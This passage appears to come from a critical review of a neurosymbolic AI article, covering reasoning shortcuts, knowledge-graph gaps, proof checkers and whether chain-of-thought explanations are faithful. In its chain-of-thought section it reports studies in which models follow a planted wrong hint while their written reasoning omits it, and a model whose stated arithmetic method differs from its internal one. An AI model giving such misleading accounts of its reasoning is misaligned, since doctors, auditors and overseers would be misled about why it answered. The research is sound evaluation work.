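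All of the measured gain in safety therefore came from selecting questions with the same list used to grade them. A program that prefers questions with approved words will produce questions with more approved words. The result does show that the constraint worked, and that it didn't make the questions less similar to the reference questions. A hospital with a well-tested list of things a chatbot must never ask could find such a filter useful. But the experiment provides very little evidence about whether ProKnow's questions are safer for patients.

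The printed rules also contain mistakes. The formula for the lexicon step picks the question with the *least* overlap with the list, but in the text, overlap is what makes a question safe. The results fit the text, so this is probably a misprint, but a developer who followed the formula would build a system that avoids the approved words.

The published paper also defines the safety metric with a formula. The definition describes the listed concepts as ones that experts consider unsafe, yet the formula gives better scores to questions that contain them. The formula can only produce values from 0 to 1, so it cannot have produced a score of 2.2. The printed sample of the lexicon lists "melancholy" under anxiety and "panicky" under depression, as if the two headings had been swapped.

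The published rules contradict the description of the system. Such errors are fairly common in research papers, but they matter more here because the appeal of symbolic rules is that people can read and check them.

Roy and colleagues report a negative outcome 18% of the time. Their examples are mistakes about order. The system gave "Do you feel nervous?" and "Do you feel nervous often?" the same rank, although the first should come earlier. They say the other 82% of questions were safe, explainable and in line with clinical guidelines, but they still judged safety by the word list. Asking two questions in the wrong order is a fairly mild fault, but it would happen often. If each question carried an independent 18% risk, only about 14% of ten-question interviews would be free of errors.

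## Checking the explanation and safety claims against later research

Sheth, Roy and Gaur did not test most of the article's claims about trust in their own experiments. Those claims require that the symbols mean what their names suggest, that the reasoning shown is what produced the answer, and that the stored knowledge is correct. Other researchers have since studied these conditions.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

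In an end-to-end differentiable pipeline, developers usually label only the final answers. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* how this leads to reasoning shortcuts. For example, a network might learn to read handwritten digits from just two pairs, a 4 and a 5 labelled with their sum, 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled with theirs, 5.

The network could learn to read all four digits correctly. It could also learn to read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, which still gives the correct sums in training, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both versions get a perfect training score, but the second will answer 7 instead of 6 when given a 4 and a 2.

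Training can't distinguish the two versions, because the system's probability for a label is the total probability of all the concepts that would produce it. Nine ordered pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* that a network can read every one of these pairs as 8 and 2 without penalty.

The driving example from Marconato and colleagues is more worrying. A car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, though its explanation is false. But if the developers then add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the car may drive at people, because the network labels them as red lights. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians wouldn't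 prevent this, since the proof would only cover whatever the network labels as a pedestrian.

So a shortcut undermines both the audit trail and the safety rules in 2(b), the category that Sheth, Roy and Gaur rate highest. PK-iL could have a mild version of this problem, because training adjusts its thresholds to reproduce the final labels rather than to detect each condition correctly. The fixed wording of the conditions probably limits the damage.

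Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured the problem on a digit-addition task whose training data cover only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. One system used Semantic Loss, a common method that penalises a network for breaking the rules. It got 99% of the sums right but only 8% of the digits.

The proposed remedy needs one labelled image of each digit. The network turns every image into a list of numbers and assigns a new image to the digit whose labelled example is nearest. This raised digit accuracy to 98% and got 97% of the sums right. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same labelled images, along with more than 150 altered copies, gave only 52%. Repeating the pretraining before every round of training worked nearly as well with Semantic Loss (95%) but failed with another method, Logic Tensor Networks (27%).

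Galván-López and colleagues also use one labelled example per concept, but their method doesn't need a new training formula for each task. It keeps a list of solutions that satisfy the rules and favours those that look most like the labelled examples. Digit accuracy was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the solutions without such examples. On small sudoku boards of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99%, compared with 32%.

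These results are impressive for so little labelling, but handwritten digits are easy to tell apart. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried their remedy on real dashcam images, with 126 frames labelled for 21 concepts. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses a concept or reports one that isn't there. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, still far too low for anyone to rely on the car's stated reasons.

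Part of the problem is the training data, in which people appear as obstacles in only 116 of 16,080 frames. The annotators also marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was the reason for stopping, so a frame with people crossing at a red light may have no pedestrian label. A network could agree perfectly with these labels and still fail to detect people reliably.

Developers can look for some shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, with an example in which a network swaps 1 and 2 and still satisfies every addition rule. If a developer can swap two names without changing what the rules require, a network can't learn from the rules which is which. Pedestrians and red lights can be swapped this way in the original driving rule. Checking for swaps would miss the misread digits above,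 because they are not a simple swap. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries account for the wrong solutions and when they don't.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a design closer to the federated pipeline. A model that handles both images and text identifies the concepts, and a separate symbolic program applies the rules. Accuracy held up across all the tasks when the number of objects in the images changed. Larger models recognised concepts better but did not necessarily reason better, which supports the article's case for giving the reasoning to a symbolic program. A model that has already learned what a pedestrian looks like from general training is also less likely to learn a false meaning from the task's final answers.

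### Explanations that leave out the cause

A language model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. Sheth, Roy and Gaur write that tracing it greatly helps explanation, and many other researchers have assumed the same. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 and found that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked. A language model sorted the papers, so the counts are approximate.

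Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who looked inside the model found that it partly used something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

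*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones). They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

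The removal tests are weaker evidence than they look. A doctor might rely on three findings that all point to appendicitis, yet removing any one of them would leave the diagnosis unchanged. Correct answers probably have more of this overlapping support. Wrong answers may also be less stable, so that almost any change to the question can flip them. Consistent with this, answers that varied more between identical runs also changed more often when a concept was removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses interactions between steps.

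In their other main test, which gives stronger evidence, they added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, though Claude followed it about as often as the others. A doctor reading most of these explanations would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the added line.

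How often models acknowledge using a hint depends heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another in which the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also reports a finding that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than others. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Exam questions that a model could answer from memory may therefore produce its least faithful chains of thought. The models in these studies are no longer the latest, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer ones.

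Still, the article's claim is too strong. A chain of thought can give an auditor useful leads, but it can't show by itself why a model recommended a drug. Patients are also poorly equipped to notice a problem. Afolabi and colleagues showed five doctors and ten laypeople three models' answers to 30 real patient questions. The doctors saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

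A log of tool calls is a more reliable explanation than written reasoning, because the program records what it ran. Mättas, Järv and Tammet make a similar distinction in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, where they count written reasoning as symbolic only if a program executes or checks it. A language model that writes the final advice could still ignore what the interaction checker found, unless developers have an ordinary program issue the warning.

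### When the knowledge is wrong or missing

Language models also invent facts, and knowledge grounding is supposed to reduce this by tying their answers to a checkable source. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. One speaker, Artur d'Avila Garcez, argued that tool-using agents had not solved the problem of invented facts, and that one bad fabrication can destroy trust for a long time.

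A knowledge graph can correct an invented fact only if the graph contains the right fact and the system uses it. Mättas and colleagues therefore avoid treating grounded answers as guaranteed to be correct. A model can look up the right entry and misreport it, or cite a source that doesn't support its answer.

An incomplete graph causes errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a graph contains 95 of every 100 dangerous drug interactions. A checker that reads the graph perfectly will still miss the other five, and its log will show "no interaction recorded" for them, just as it does for a safe combination. That entry is accurate, but a patient may well take it to mean that the drugs are safe to take together.

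If the graph contains a false link, the system will repeat the mistake and cite the link as its reason. The explanation will be faithful, since the link did produce the answer, but the advice will be wrong. This error is still easier to fix than one inside a neural network, because a pharmacist who notices the false link can delete it.

Some links in a knowledge graph are predictions. Chiatti and colleagues describe AnyBURL, a program that finds patterns in a knowledge graph and turns them into readable rules. One of its rules is that if a drug targets a gene and that gene is associated with a symptom, the drug is likely to treat the symptom. This rule is a sensible way to choose drugs for further research but a poor basis for a prescription. If developers store such predictions alongside established facts, they need to record where each link came from so that an auditor can tell clinical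 findings from predictions.

### Proof checkers need an exact statement

Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to the kind of assurance that Sheth, Roy and Gaur want. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program rejects the proof unless every step follows from the rules. A proof that passes is sound even if the model that wrote it gave an entirely misleading chain of thought.

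But the program checks only the theorem it receives. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who overlooks this can prove something other than what they meant. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the theorem's statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

Mathematics suits this arrangement because many of its problems already have exact statements, so whoever checks a proof knows what it has to establish. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem precisely long before AI helped produce the proofs of autumn 2026.

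Clinical guidelines are rarely so exact. A guideline might recommend considering a drug if symptoms are severe and the likely benefits outweigh the risks. Before a program can check that, somebody has to decide what counts as severe and how to weigh a benefit against a risk. Regulations that require "reasonable" or "appropriate" measures raise the same difficulty. Dose limits and lists of forbidden drug combinations are much easier to formalise, and a hospital could sensibly start with those.

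An exact rule can still be a bad one. For example, a program could prove that a system always follows the PK-iL team's one-condition rule for depression, but that rule is too loose.

### What researchers now ask for

Chiatti and colleagues propose four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). A system's position on one scale does not necessarily determine its position on another. The last column applies the scales to the drug checker.

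| Principle | One end of the scale | Other end | What to find out about a drug checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Implicit pattern-matching | Formal logic | Does a rule or a network combine the facts? |
| Assurances | Needs outside validation | Verified by design | Can it ever approve a listed dangerous combination? |
| Interfacing | Lists of numbers | Symbols with exact meanings | Can a pharmacist read and correct what it uses? |
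| Learning | Continual learning from data and knowledge | No learning | What changes when new evidence arrives? |

The assurances scale is the most useful addition to the article's own ratings. Those ratings cover whole categories of systems, whereas Chiatti and colleagues define assurances relative to given requirements, such as never entering an unsafe state. They also distinguish rules that training only encourages a system to follow from rules that its design makes impossible to break. A buyer can ask which requirements a system meets and what evidence supports this.

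None of the four scales directly measures whether a network's concepts are correct. The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights could still use formal logic and readable symbols, and its outputs could obey every rule. A buyer would need to test the concepts separately, on examples people have labelled for that purpose.

Hitzler and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl participants want a theory that would let developers specify a system, choose a design and then prove that the design has properties such as safety or robustness. For now, the field's best practices are based on experience. The 34 participants also did not settle basic questions of definition, including whether language models by themselves, or models that retrieve facts from a graph, should count as neurosymbolic. Garcez and several other participants helped to write the RAIL principles, so the two documents are not independent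 evidence of what the field thinks.

### How the article can be cited

The survey by Mättas and colleagues, which covers work from 2020 to 2025, cites two 2023 pieces by Sheth and colleagues, probably including this article, for motivation. It lists them among "conceptual roadmaps and position pieces" that explain why and how to combine neural networks with symbols. Under the survey's rules, a position piece can be cited to show what its authors argue, but not as evidence that a method works. The survey also cites a 2024 piece by Sheth and Roy for design choices and their trade-offs.

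Mättas and colleagues define the field more narrowly than the article does. They treat tool calling as a neighbouring field unless the model produces something a symbolic program can execute or check. A LangChain system that only fetches web pages would fall outside their definition, while one that sends "warfarin, ibuprofen" to a rule-based interaction checker could fall inside it. Anyone citing the article for a definition should say which kind of system they mean.

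A writer can cite the article as motivation, as a source for the four categories, and for a broad definition of neurosymbolic AI, as long as they don't present that definition as the agreed one. The article is not evidence that neurosymbolic systems are more trustworthy, because its ratings are opinions and its one experiment did not test the comparison in the caption. A writer who needs that evidence should cite a test of the particular system and state the requirement the system had to meet and the accuracy of its concepts as well as its answers.
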